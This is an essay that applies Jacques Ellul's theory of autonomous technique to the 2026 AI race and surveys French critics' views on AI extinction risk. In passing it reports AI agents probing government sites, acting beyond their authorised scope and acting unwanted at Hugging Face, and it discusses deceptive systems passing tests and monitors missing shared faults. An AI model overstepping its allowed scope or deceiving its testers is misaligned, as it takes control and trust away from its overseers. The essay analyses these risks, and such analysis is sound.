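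Somebody has to choose what to measure before methods can be compared by numbers, and that choice is easy to overlook. For example, if the system cannot explain to customers why it refused their claims, the insurer must decide whether explanations matter. Ellul knew that people sometimes abandon an excellent method after looking at it from another point of view, as when companies broke up the huge factories they had built. He replied that they were still only improving the method. But if every reason for changing a method counts as a search for efficiency, it is hard to say what would count as a free choice.

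Self-augmentation is growth that nobody plans. Thousands of engineers make small improvements, which accumulate until anyone with the right training can take the next big step. Ellul pointed out that by 1939 physicists in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached about the same point in atomic research. In AI, chips designed for video games turned out to suit neural networks, and engineers now use neural networks to help design chips.

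Ellul stated two laws of self-augmentation: within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically, because each new technique can combine with the existing ones. Whether the growth is geometric depends on which combinations are counted. The number of possible pairs grows rapidly but not geometrically, from 45 with ten techniques to 190 with twenty. If combinations of any size count, each new technique doubles their number, which is geometric growth, but most of them will be useless.

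Technique also grows by creating problems that only more technique can solve. Ellul's example was the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which washed so much rubbish into rivers that engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water. Programs that write students' essays have similarly created a market for programs that detect such essays, and then for programs that disguise them.

### Unity and universality

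Ellul rejected the idea that technique is neutral and everything depends on how people use it. He held that techniques form a whole, so nobody can keep the good ones and discard the bad. His main example was atomic energy. He thought researchers had to build the bomb before they could build a power station, because the bomb was easier. He quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul's account simplifies the history, since the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded.

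The argument works better for AI. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software so that engineers can repair it has also found a flaw that a thief could exploit. A company can offer this ability to some customers and refuse it to others, so its uses are not quite inseparable, but the company cannot build the useful ability without the dangerous one.

Ellul used "universality" to mean that technique spreads to every country and every activity. He expected India and Greenland to keep looking different while their methods became essentially the same. Laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco train AI models on much the same principles, although their governments disagree about most other things. People use the same chatbot for tax returns, sermons and love letters.

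By 1977 Ellul thought that separate techniques had joined into a system. *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980), the English version of his 1977 book, explains the change by comparing old and new factories. In the old factory, a breakdown in one workshop did not affect the others, because each had its own stocks. The new factory is a single continuous process that depends on a constant flow of information, so it needs computers. This makes the factory more efficient, but a failure in one part can now spread to the rest.

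### What autonomy means

When Ellul called technique autonomous, he meant that no political, economic or moral authority sets its direction. He started from the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who treated a factory as a closed organism and set aside what it made and why. Ellul thought whole societies had come to treat technique this way. People still argue about morality, but they consider a technical question settled once they know what works.

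Some readers took this to mean that nothing could ever affect technique. In *The Technological System*, Ellul answered by comparing technique to a sovereign state, which is constrained by its neighbours and limited means but is still different from a colony. A government can halt technical progress for a time, but he thought politics would eventually lose a conflict with technique, and that the decision would ruin the government that had made it. An economy can fund research or fail to, but he denied that it ever determines the direction of technical progress.

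His example was Peru, which in 1968 asked Soviet experts how to mine the copper at Cuajone. They studied the deposits and advised Peru to give the work to the Americans, because only the Americans had the necessary technology. A government that distrusts American companies may buy their AI models for the same reason. The example shows that people set ideology aside for superior technology, but it does not show that nobody was directing the American mining industry.

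In Ellul's sense, technique can be autonomous without machines having wills. He compared the information circuits of the modern factory to a brain, but warned that the structure was "not alive in any way". The factory could not run without people who were well trained, attentive and unlikely to go on strike. Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023) likewise says that people build and run the whole system, but from within, and that they judge it by standards they have learned from it, such as productivity and control.

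Taken literally, Ellul's argument is that engineers, managers and ministers each do what seems efficient, and together they move society in a direction that none of them chose, just as drivers can cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted. His style makes it easy to miss that technique has no will of its own in this account. He wrote that it worships nothing and tolerates no judgement, as though it were a tyrant.

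### Autonomous technique and AI takeover

On Ellul's account, the makers of AI never controlled the direction of technical development, so no system has to rebel for them to lack control. In the usual picture of an AI takeover, they are in control until the system turns against them. A perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger of a takeover, but it would not solve Ellul's problem, because companies and armies would still have to adopt it once their rivals had. His theory is much closer to the slow failure that Paul Christiano described in 2019, in which people gradually lose the ability to correct the systems they rely on.

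The two dangers combine when people remove themselves from the work. Ellul thought people would keep doing this because human intervention is a source of error. He noted that callers got one telephone number in ten wrong, and he expected the "electronic brain" to reach an intellectual power beyond any human being. An AI agent that stops every ten minutes to ask for permission is slower than one that doesn't. If customers prefer the faster agent, companies have a reason to remove the checks one at a time. If an agent then acts against its makers' intentions, nobody may be watching. Ellul's theory would explain how society became so vulnerable to such an agent, but not why the agent had a harmful goal.

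Many researchers hope to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. In the last chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) discussed a similar hope, that "thinking machines" would help people to cope with their technical surroundings. He dismissed such machines as "techniques of the second degree, and nothing more". This was too quick, because a smoke alarm is also a technical remedy for a danger that is often technical, and it saves lives. A second device's usefulness depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. Two AI models trained in the same way on the same data might well miss the same fault.

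### Bluff and accident

*Le Bluff technologique* is about the way people talk about technology. The bluff is the claim that technology will solve every problem, including those it has caused, which leads people to stop looking for other answers. Against it, Ellul set four propositions:

- All technical progress has a price.
- It raises more problems than it solves.
- Its harmful effects are inseparable from its good ones.
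- It always has effects that nobody can foresee.

The second claim is the most doubtful, because nobody can count problems, and a parent whose child has been vaccinated against polio would probably reject it. Ellul's idea of bluff is more useful for AI. A company that promises to cure cancer and one that warns of extinction both describe their product as immensely powerful, and Ellul's readers have reason to be suspicious of both, though they cannot tell from a company's motives whether its warning is true.

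Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and philosopher of speed, held that each invention brings its own accident, as the ship brought the shipwreck and the railway brought the derailment. He wanted people to study accidents instead of treating them as bad luck, and proposed a museum of accidents. He also feared a "general accident", which would strike everywhere at once because networks connect everything instantly. Applying his method to AI would mean asking what a system is for and then how that purpose could go wrong. A machine that acts on its own brings the accident of acting where nobody wanted it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. However, the method doesn't estimate how often the accident will happen. Ships still sink, but lifeboats, radio and better forecasts have made sea travel far safer.

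### What would refute Ellul

In the 1964 foreword to his first book, Ellul named three things that could prove his forecast wrong. A general war might destroy technological society, or God might intervene. The third, and the only one that offers a practical test, is that an increasing number of people might become aware of the threat and decide to change the course of events.

Ellul made his theory harder to test by allowing only two outcomes when the state intervenes in technical matters. He wrote that intervention for theoretical or sentimental reasons has a negative effect or none, and he considered any intervention that works to be a political technique itself. A successful law therefore could not count as evidence against the theory.

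A fairer test has to be set in advance. Ellul would be wrong if a company or government gave up a working, profitable method for moral or political reasons, rather than because of a fault, and kept to its decision after rivals had gone ahead. Germany came close when it shut its last nuclear power stations in April 2023 while France kept its own. Ellul would have expected the Germans to regret the decision, and some German politicians already say they do.

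### The AI race in 2026

Some evidence from 2026 fits Ellul's theory very well. In February Anthropic rewrote the policy that contains its main safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company thus gave up a moral rule it had made for itself because of what its rivals might do.

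Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned the same month. Aleteia, a Catholic news site, connected his resignation letter with Ellul's theory and quoted him as saying that he had seen how hard it is to let our values govern our actions. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was another refusal of this kind. The company continued without either of them, as Ellul would have predicted. He held that technical progress no longer depends on particular people, because anyone with the right training can do the job.

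Developers have also begun to use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. The company's own models made these ratings. Ellul described the human role in technical progress as no more than that of a catalyst, and these figures seem to show the human role shrinking in a similar way.

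People still do more than Ellul allowed for. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. OpenAI, which announced an "automated research intern" in September, said in *Research acceleration* that people still set its research priorities.

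The laboratories also stopped some of their work, which is the best evidence against Ellul. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. These pauses did not last long. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later.

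OpenAI went further in late September and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved outside tools. It would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

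Holding back the product was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, since Google announced its own new model on 30 September. But it doesn't pass the test, because OpenAI was withholding a faulty product, not giving up the technology. Ellul expected people to abandon a technique when they discovered its harmful effects, and then to replace it with an improved one. In 1977 he even suggested that the technological system tends to produce its own brakes as well as its own accelerators, though he called this the most uncertain part of his description.

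### The calls to slow down

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, is a more direct challenge because it proposes slowing down systems that work. Its three steps are independent evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

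Embedded evaluators may find good reasons to slow down, but their presence alone doesn't slow the race. The other two steps could, but no company can take them alone. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Ellul had written that the worst reproach in modern society is that someone is holding technique back.

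The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" comes closer to what Ellul hoped for, because he had asked people to resist in their own professions and this appeal came from inside the industry. But the staff were asking someone else to make the decision. It would be evidence against Ellul's theory if employers acted on the letter and kept to their decision, or if enough of the staff refused to continue.

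None of this refutes Ellul, but the race doesn't prove him right either, because ordinary competition would produce the same behaviour if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be a binding agreement to slow down, made by the companies or their governments and verifiable by inspectors. If competition is the cause, most companies should welcome the agreement. Ellul would expect them to look for ways round it, because he thought technicians revere technique and pursue it without needing a reason. He remarked that when asked why, they offer commonplaces about the happiness of the human race.

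Anthropic's own explanation for building AI is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should be among those building it. This may be true, but Ellul warned in the 1964 foreword to *The Technological Society* that if people give up their responsibility and seek only to adapt and succeed, the forces acting on them become inevitable.

### Determinism and the missing programme

Critics have often called Ellul a determinist. He replied in the foreword that he was describing the behaviour of large groups, as a doctor describes the likely course of a disease, and that he did not deny individual freedom. He was forecasting the probable outcome if people did not "pull themselves together", which in Dupuy's terms is a conditional warning rather than a prophecy.

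The rest of the book is harder to read in this way. Ellul wrote that it was too late to limit technique, and he called it vanity to pretend anyone could check or guide it. The foreword, written ten years later for American readers, is more cautious. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, took a milder view in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought societies drift as people adopt one useful device after another and accept the unplanned consequences. Drift can explain most of what Ellul observed without implying that nobody could have guided technique.

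A related objection is that Ellul left people out. The French sociologist Henri Lefebvre saw only scattered technical objects and the people who use them. Ellul accepted in *The Technological System* that a complete account must include people, but he argued that one must first study the system without them, as a physicist ignores friction to find a law. This is a reasonable way to begin, but a prediction about real events has to include the friction. A forecast of the AI race that leaves out pauses, resignations and laws will make the race look more inevitable than it is.

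Ellul also offered little guidance for collective action. He proposed no solutions in his first book because he saw no sign of one in the existing facts and thought it would be dishonest to invent one. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* summarizes his view as being that learning to use a single technique well hardly matters, and that only a global change in habits or values would be enough. This gives little help to an official who must soon decide whether to license an AI system.

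Ellul was particularly scornful of writers who expected the state to take control of technology. He said they imagined an all-powerful state that never abused its power, and he asked who would staff it: "Saints and martyrs?" A state able to master technology would have to consist of technicians, who would think as technicians do. This applies to AI too, since the people best qualified to inspect an AI company have often worked for one. But inspection can still be useful, since air-safety inspectors are also technicians and they ground aircraft against manufacturers' wishes.

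Ellul was less passive than his theory suggests. He took part in the French Resistance, and in the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau fought the state's plans to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism. In *Changer de révolution* (1982) he sketched a political programme that would use automation and small computers to shorten the working day and decentralise power. By 1988 he thought the opportunity had passed.

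Ellul's advice to individuals is hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. If anyone with the right training can do the job, an engineer who refuses will be replaced. Refusal can slow the work only if many people refuse together, which requires an organisation, such as a union, or a law that binds every employer. His theory therefore seems to call for the kind of collective action he trusted least.

### Ownership and power

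Followers of Marx object that Ellul blamed technique for what owners do. A few companies own the most powerful AI models, and their directors choose what to build and whom to dismiss. Calling the result autonomous excuses them too easily. In *Technology is capital*, Millett puts Ellul beside Marx and Jacques Camatte, a French theorist of the domination of capital, and the title suggests that the emphasis should be on capital.

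Ellul answered that it was "useless to rail against capitalism", because the machine had created the modern world. A new owner would use the same methods for the same reasons. When a machine replaces workers, a capitalist dismisses them and a socialist state sends them to another town. Ellul considered both inhumane. The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership and admired technical progress even more than the West did. This answer is good but not conclusive, because the Soviet Union was competing with the United States, and its leaders might have been less keen on technology without a rival.

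Ellul's own examples also show that owners have power over technique. He wrote that capitalists bought patents to suppress new machines, and that in 1933 England's largest glass factory was bought and destroyed. He concluded that technical progress would eventually crush capitalism because capitalism could not absorb it. Seventy years later, capitalists are paying for most of the AI race. Ellul may have been right that new owners would continue technical progress, but the present owners can still decide which systems to release or withhold.

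### Ellul's reception in America and France

*La Technique* attracted little attention when it appeared in Paris, and copies of the first edition were still available seven years later. In 1961 the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research centre in California that was looking for European books on technology. John Wilkinson, a member of the centre's staff, translated the book. Its American publisher, Alfred A. Knopf, expected so little of it that he called the project "Knopf's folly".

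Ellul's ideas were already disputed in America before the translation came out in 1964. He sent a long essay to a 1962 conference on technology in Santa Barbara, where, according to Matlack (2015), the participants challenged his claims. The editor of the conference papers wrote that people must put technology under "the control of reason", but Ellul doubted that this was still possible. Matlack argues in *Confronting the Technological Society* that it is unfair to call Ellul a doomsayer, because his other writings and his religious faith change the meaning of his pessimism. The sociologist Robert K. Merton took a similar view in his foreword to the translation. He thought readers could learn from Ellul without agreeing with him, and that they should look for the flaws in his gloomy forecasts.

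Two books published in France in 2026 present Ellul as a guide to AI. *Penser le XXIe siècle avec Jacques Ellul* collects papers from a conference held in Bordeaux in 2024, thirty years after his death. Fabula's notice says that his thought helps readers understand the rapid progress of AI, and that he first became known in the English-speaking world. *Entre technique et liberté* is an anthology of more than 1,200 pages. Patrick Chastenet, a political scientist who studied under Ellul and became his friend, edited both.

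In *Jacques Ellul*, a review of the two books, Caraco (2026) states that AI fits Ellul's definition of technique perfectly. It does, but so does almost any efficient method, so we can't use the definition to judge whether AI is more dangerous than, for example, a filing system. Caraco finds Ellul valuable for diagnosis and thinks Ellul's outlook on action is more individual than collective. He also reports that Chastenet draws on Ellul to argue that people should stop treating AI as sacred when they hear others call it inevitable.

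The anthology contains *Le Système technicien* and three other books, on propaganda, on hope, and on anarchism and Christianity. Fabula quotes a passage from it in which Ellul invites readers to establish a "trembling freedom" within technical progress. The anthology omits *La Technique* and *Le Bluff technologique*, so a French reader who wants to understand AI will find Ellul's theory as he stated it in 1977, before most offices had a computer.

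## What today's French critics of technology say about AI extinction

Most living French critics of technology reject the claim that AI could end humanity, though several of them call AI a catastrophe. They fear that people will lose their skills, judgement and language to machines that a few companies own, and they tend to regard talk of extinction as a story that suits those companies.

### Stiegler, Alombert and the two sides of technology

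Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), one of the best-known French philosophers of technology, held that human beings have always kept part of their minds outside their bodies, in tools, writing and images, so new tools change how people think. Marx had described how workers' skill passes into machines. Stiegler called this loss of skill "proletarianisation" and thought it had spread from factory work to everyday life and then to theoretical knowledge. A doctor who always accepts a program's diagnosis and can no longer make one herself has lost knowledge in this sense, even if her patients do well.

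Stiegler described every technology as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. He took the term from Plato's *Phaedrus* and Jacques Derrida's commentary on it. In Plato's story, the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for forgetting. The king replies that people who rely on written texts will stop using their memories and repeat things they don't understand.

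In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, the philosopher Anne Alombert, who has written a book on Stiegler, applies the story to chatbots. She argues that people who let a chatbot write for them may lose the ability to express themselves, as Plato feared that readers would lose their memory. Culture may also become more uniform, because a language model produces the most probable words and so tends to leave out the odd expressions from which new ideas come. This will get worse as models learn from text that other models wrote. Finally, the model produces fluent text without regard to truth, like the sophists Plato attacked, and propagandists can now do this on an industrial scale.

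Alombert calls superintelligence a "mythology", which she finds in the writings of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil and in the open letter of March 2023, signed by Elon Musk and others, which called for a pause in AI development. She cites two French philosophers against it. Gilbert Simondon complained that people imagine the robot as a double of man with a soul of its own, though people design, make and use it. Georges Canguilhem said in 1980 that phrases such as "conscious machine" had turned a scientific model into propaganda that hides the people making decisions behind the machine. Alombert thinks the problem is badly posed, and that we should ask what automated language will do to our minds and societies rather than whether machines will think. She does not conclude that AI is safe.

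She went further in a conversation that Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026) published as *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle*. Human intelligence has always been artificial, she said, from cut flints to ChatGPT, so it makes no sense to treat humans and machines as rivals. She likened asking whether an algorithm is clever or stupid to asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She also thinks that comparing people to machines has political effects, because if people are only calculating machines, an employer may as well replace them with better ones.

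This is a good answer to someone who fears that a machine will become conscious and hate us. But the scenarios that worry most AI safety researchers do not require consciousness, only a system that pursues a goal effectively and has enough access to computers and money to do damage. Alombert supplies part of the case for concern when she reads Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game as a prediction that people would build machines able to deceive, not machines able to think. Safety researchers fear deception because a system that misled its testers could pass every test.

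Alombert could reply that people give these systems their goals and access. That is a reason to hold companies responsible, but it does not make an accident less likely. She blames the harm on a few near-monopolies, not on the technology itself. As a remedy, she prefers projects such as Wikipedia, whose contributors debate and check each other's work. Common ownership could make culture less uniform and reduce manipulation, but a commonly owned laboratory could still build a system that its researchers did not know how to control.

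### Éric Sadin and the counter-summit

Éric Sadin, a Parisian writer born in 1973, sounds more like a prophet of doom than any of the others. According to El País' *Éric Sadin* (2026), he could not sleep on the night ChatGPT appeared, 30 November 2022, because he saw a catastrophe for civilisation that nobody else seemed to notice. His book *Le désert de nous-mêmes* ("the desert of ourselves") had sold more than 32,000 copies by May 2026, according to Entrevue's *« Nous déléguons déjà notre pensée aux machines »*.

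Sadin distinguishes generative AI, which does work that used to exercise people's intellectual and creative faculties, from earlier programs such as the navigation app Waze, which told people what to do but left them to do it. When machines replaced manual workers, the workers' children could find jobs in services, which now account for nearly 80 per cent of employment. Sadin sees no further sector for lawyers, translators and architects to move into. He also considers the language of chatbots dead, because it comes from correlations in past texts and so offers a future that repeats the past.

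Sadin expects politics to suffer too. In an interview with the Spanish news agency EFE, he predicted that candidates in the next French and American presidential elections would deliver speeches that machines had written and adapted to each audience (Lloberas Cardona, *Éric Sadin, filósofo, opina que la IA redefinirá lo político*).

Sadin and Alombert both exaggerate how much language models merely repeat the past. By late 2026, AI systems were producing mathematical proofs that no one had written before. A critic can still say that a proof is a narrow kind of novelty, and is little evidence of whether a chatbot will make people's letters and novels more alike.

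Sadin is scornful of the idea of superintelligence. He told El País that Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, was an idea fit for a backward adolescent. He thinks people will surrender to AI out of laziness, without having to be conquered. Yet he also foresees a world that increasingly excludes human beings from its organisation. Paul Christiano described a similar process in 2019 as one way humanity could permanently lose control. Sadin does not explain why a world that no longer needed people to run it would keep looking after them. He may think a life of passive dependence is bad enough. Dupuy has a similar fear about climate change, that people will adapt to it through their "incredible capacity" to bear misery and oppression.

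In February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in Paris. Sadin and the journalist Éric Barbier organised a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde on 10 February, where teachers, translators, journalists and others described what generative AI was doing to their work. This suited Sadin, who argues from harm that people can already see. Workers can give first-hand accounts of harm such as losing clients, but not of human extinction. In *Èric Sadin, filósofo*, an August 2026 interview with the Argentine news site elDiarioAR, he mentioned disoriented teachers, adolescents emotionally dependent on chatbots, and streaming services on which he said 30 per cent of the music came from AI.

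Sadin thinks governments should have banned generative AI the day after its release. He is less clear about what they should do now. In April 2026 he said people could neither ban nor regulate it, at least where it did a job better and more cheaply, and could only defend the greatness of their work. By June he was calling for "counter-societies" that do not depend on ever more automation, and he praised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. A ban in 2022 would have addressed the danger of extinction as thoroughly as the loss of human faculties, so critics worried about either could have supported the same law.

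### Pièces et main d'œuvre

Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Grenoble group that had helped disrupt the public debate on nanotechnology, is more hostile to AI than either of them. It rejects the label "ethical" AI as firmly as AI itself. Its *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* consists of a preface by the group and a longer text by a reader, a physicist who teaches in a secondary school. In the preface, the group calls AI a machine for making people stupid, just as junk food, screens and cars make them unfit.

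The physicist starts from his own classroom, where homework has become pointless because pupils copy it from a chatbot. He thinks reasoning is like physical fitness, which people lose if they stop training. He expects people to give up their independence cheerfully, just as drivers and hikers already follow a satellite navigator without looking at the road. In the end, he thinks, they will not understand that there was something to defend. He does not expect a coup by computers or an "apocalyptic singularity" that wipes out humanity.

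He considers the warning that AI will exterminate us an old trick, which some people use to make everything else AI does look harmless or even desirable by comparison. He is nearly as dismissive of a moratorium, and asks which problem a delay of one, five or ten years would solve. A delay would only postpone the problem of pupils who stop thinking, but if engineers cannot control their systems, they could use the time to learn how.

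He also compares the AI business with the tobacco companies, which paid experts to hide the effects of smoking. But several AI companies warn of the danger themselves. If we treat a company's denial of a danger as a lie and its admission as manipulation, we can't learn from its statements whether the danger exists, and we need other evidence. The physicist declines to look for it. He refuses to discuss how capable AI will be in five or twenty years because he thinks a technical debate would leave the decision to experts and exclude everyone else. He is right that citizens can reject a technology without knowing how it works. But whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on what it will be able to do, so he can't support his confident answer without the discussion he refuses to have.

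He is more hopeful than Ellul in one respect. He insists that no law of nature or history makes the spread of AI inevitable, and that society still has a choice.

### Besnier, Andler and Khamassi

Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, has written for years about the wish to escape the human condition. In *Demain les posthumains* (2009) he asked whether the future still needs us. In *L'Homme simplifié* (2012) he argued that people simplify themselves to suit their machines. His example was the telephone menu, which makes callers press the star key because it cannot understand what they want to say. Besnier also uses Anders's idea of "Promethean shame", the inferiority people feel before the perfection of the things they have made, to explain why someone might want to become more like a machine. He does not use it to argue that machines will kill us.

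Besnier returned to AI in *Intelligence artificielle*, an article for the newspaper La Croix written with the mathematician Besse and the journalist Duquesne. They complain that the name "artificial intelligence" has distorted discussion since the 1950s. They accept that algorithms surpass people at some mental tasks, but deny that this makes algorithms like us. They fear for democracy, the planet and "our humanity", and object that companies and governments invested heavily without first debating the risks and benefits.

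Daniel Andler and Mehdi Khamassi belong to a different tradition and approach the question from cognitive science. In a 2023 book, Andler argued that AI solves problems, whereas human intelligence consists largely in dealing well with situations that nobody has yet turned into a problem. For example, a program can draw up the cheapest rota for a hospital ward, but a good head nurse also notices that a colleague has just lost her father. On this view, getting better at solving problems would not by itself give AI a human mind.

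In a chapter written with Khamassi, Andler (2026) distinguishes two questions: what today's systems can do, and how far they will go. He argues that answering the first requires some idea of how the systems work, and that answering the second also requires knowing what their designers are aiming at. This is almost the opposite of the physicist's approach, because it treats the future of AI as something one can investigate.

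Khamassi's own research shows that doubts about machine intelligence can be a cause for concern. In 2024 he and two colleagues, Marceau Nahon and Raja Chatila, distinguished "strong" from "weak" alignment with human values. A strongly aligned system would understand what people value and foresee how an action could harm it. A weakly aligned one gives acceptable answers because it has learned which answers people accept, and it may fail in unfamiliar situations. If today's models don't understand us, as many French critics maintain, that is a reason not to let them run a power grid.

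### The reactions of autumn 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of extinction, French writers soon called the subject "IApocalypse" (IA is French for AI). Many of them asked who gained from the fear. On 11 September, within days of the resignation, the right-leaning site Atlantico published *Operation IApocalypse* (2026), an opinion piece that presented the attention as orchestrated. On the left, Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, argued that "existential risk" was deliberately vague. He thought it attracted investors, let the AI giants write the rules, and made people forget the energy AI consumes and the jobs it threatens.

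The trade union magazine NVO agreed, and its *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) also claimed that research had tirelessly refuted the belief. This goes too far. Researchers disagree about the danger, and while they can show that a particular argument for such a forecast is bad, nobody in 2026 can refute a forecast about 2036.

In *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, Jean-Lou Fourquet and Jean Cattan (2026) use "apocalypse" to mean what AI does to democracy, which they see as the real danger. The subtitle refers to "our souls served on a platter". Fourquet had previously written a book on the "dictatorship of algorithms" with the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. Concern about democracy is compatible with concern about extinction, because if AI could end humanity, citizens who no longer knew what to believe would find it harder to agree on stopping it.

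The philosopher Marianne Durano, writing on the Catholic site Aleteia, argued that extinction is not a risk because it has already begun. In her view, AI is destroying our mental and social abilities, and robots are going to replace the children we no longer have. She quoted Jean-Louis Constanza, a co-founder of the French robotics company Wandercraft, who had said on the radio that countries chose AI fifty years ago when they stopped having children. Durano therefore sees AI as a symptom, not the cause, of humanity giving up on its future.

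This has some force as a criticism of a society that would rather build robots than raise children, but it is weak as a claim about extinction. Suppose that women everywhere had 1.6 children on average, close to the French figure. Since about 2.1 would keep the population steady, it would fall by roughly a quarter in each generation. After ten generations, or some three hundred years, there would still be about half a billion people. They could decide to have more children at any time, an opportunity to recover that a takeover by AI would not give them.

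Durano also attributes to Coxon the estimate of a 10 per cent risk of extinction by the end of the decade. The figure came from Evan Hubinger, who was speaking of the next ten years, as We Demain's *Comment l’IA pourrait-elle provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* reports. Durano notes that some technology billionaires have many children, and takes this as proof that extinction will not affect everyone. In her view, they dream of a future in which their machines and descendants rule. But having many children would not protect anyone from a system that killed everyone.

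Her last argument is better. She says that stories in which "AI" fights "humanity" conceal that some people are imposing AI on others, and let the engineers shift responsibility onto the machine. She asks why its makers don't unplug it if they are so afraid of it. They usually answer that a rival would carry on. They may be sincere, but in saying so they concede her point that the conflict is between human beings.

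We Demain was unusual in examining how AI might kill everyone. Its article ranks five scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise, and considers the precise ones more probable. It dismisses the machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power, since the machine would need planning permission for its factories and protesters would block the bulldozers. It takes biological weapons more seriously because researchers at Stanford had used an AI model to help make sixteen new viruses. The objection about power is serious, but it assumes that people would notice the factories in time and that the machine would ask for permission.

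### Whose idea of intelligence?

The critics' remarks can be combined into a stronger argument than any one of them makes. People who warn of superintelligence usually treat intelligence as a quantity, the power to reach goals by calculation, and expect machines to have more of it than we do. lundimatin, a radical online magazine, published a brochure arguing that liberal capitalism built its picture of the human being on the same reduction of intelligence to calculation. In that picture, people who care less about calculating look less human. Those who give the warning therefore accept the companies' description of their product. They also make the product sound more valuable, since a machine that could destroy the world must be worth a great deal of money, and they make the engineers seem indispensable, because only the engineers appear to understand the machine.

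In *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, the mathematician Longo compares the correlations in language models with hurricanes, which also emerge without anyone intending them. He contrasts both with the novelty that evolution and human beings produce, and warns that automatic text can conceal an abandonment of thought and new forms of authority. On this argument, the fear that AI will one day rule people distracts them from the unthinking systems they are already starting to obey.

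The argument explains well why companies might like to talk about extinction, but it does not show that they are wrong. Insurers profit from people's fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. The idea is also older than the companies. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The interests involved also conflict. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains when the public dismisses the danger, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic after four months.

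A company's motives should affect how much its warning counts. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. She thinks a company would be 90 per cent likely to issue a warning if the danger were real, and 60 per cent likely if it were not, because warnings are good for business. When she hears the warning, she should raise her estimate only to about 7 per cent. If she thinks the company would be equally likely to issue it in either case, she should stay at 5. She should lower her estimate only if she believes companies are more likely to warn of extinction when there is no danger than when there is. The critics have given good reasons to ignore what companies say, but hardly any reason to treat the warnings as evidence against the danger.

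Their objection to the word "intelligence" has a similar limit. Even if Alombert is right that intelligence is not a quantity and that machines have none, a government would still need to know whether an AI system could design a pathogen, break into a hospital's computers or copy itself to a server abroad. Engineers can test each of these abilities without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### The French who believe in the danger

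Some French groups hold that AI could end humanity. They seem to have reached this view through English-speaking researchers rather than through Dupuy, Jonas, Anders or Ellul. The best known is Pause IA, whose president, Maxime Fournes, has worked on AI for more than ten years. According to Obsant (2026), he wants a pause until people have agreed on rules, and he relays many AI researchers' warnings of an existential threat.

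Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* makes the case with numbers, the kind of argument that Dupuy rejected. It ranks people by the probability they give to a catastrophe caused by AI. The list includes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Paul Christiano, as well as the average estimate of 44 safety researchers surveyed in 2021. Pause IA warns that the survey it cites for AI engineers may have used a faulty method.

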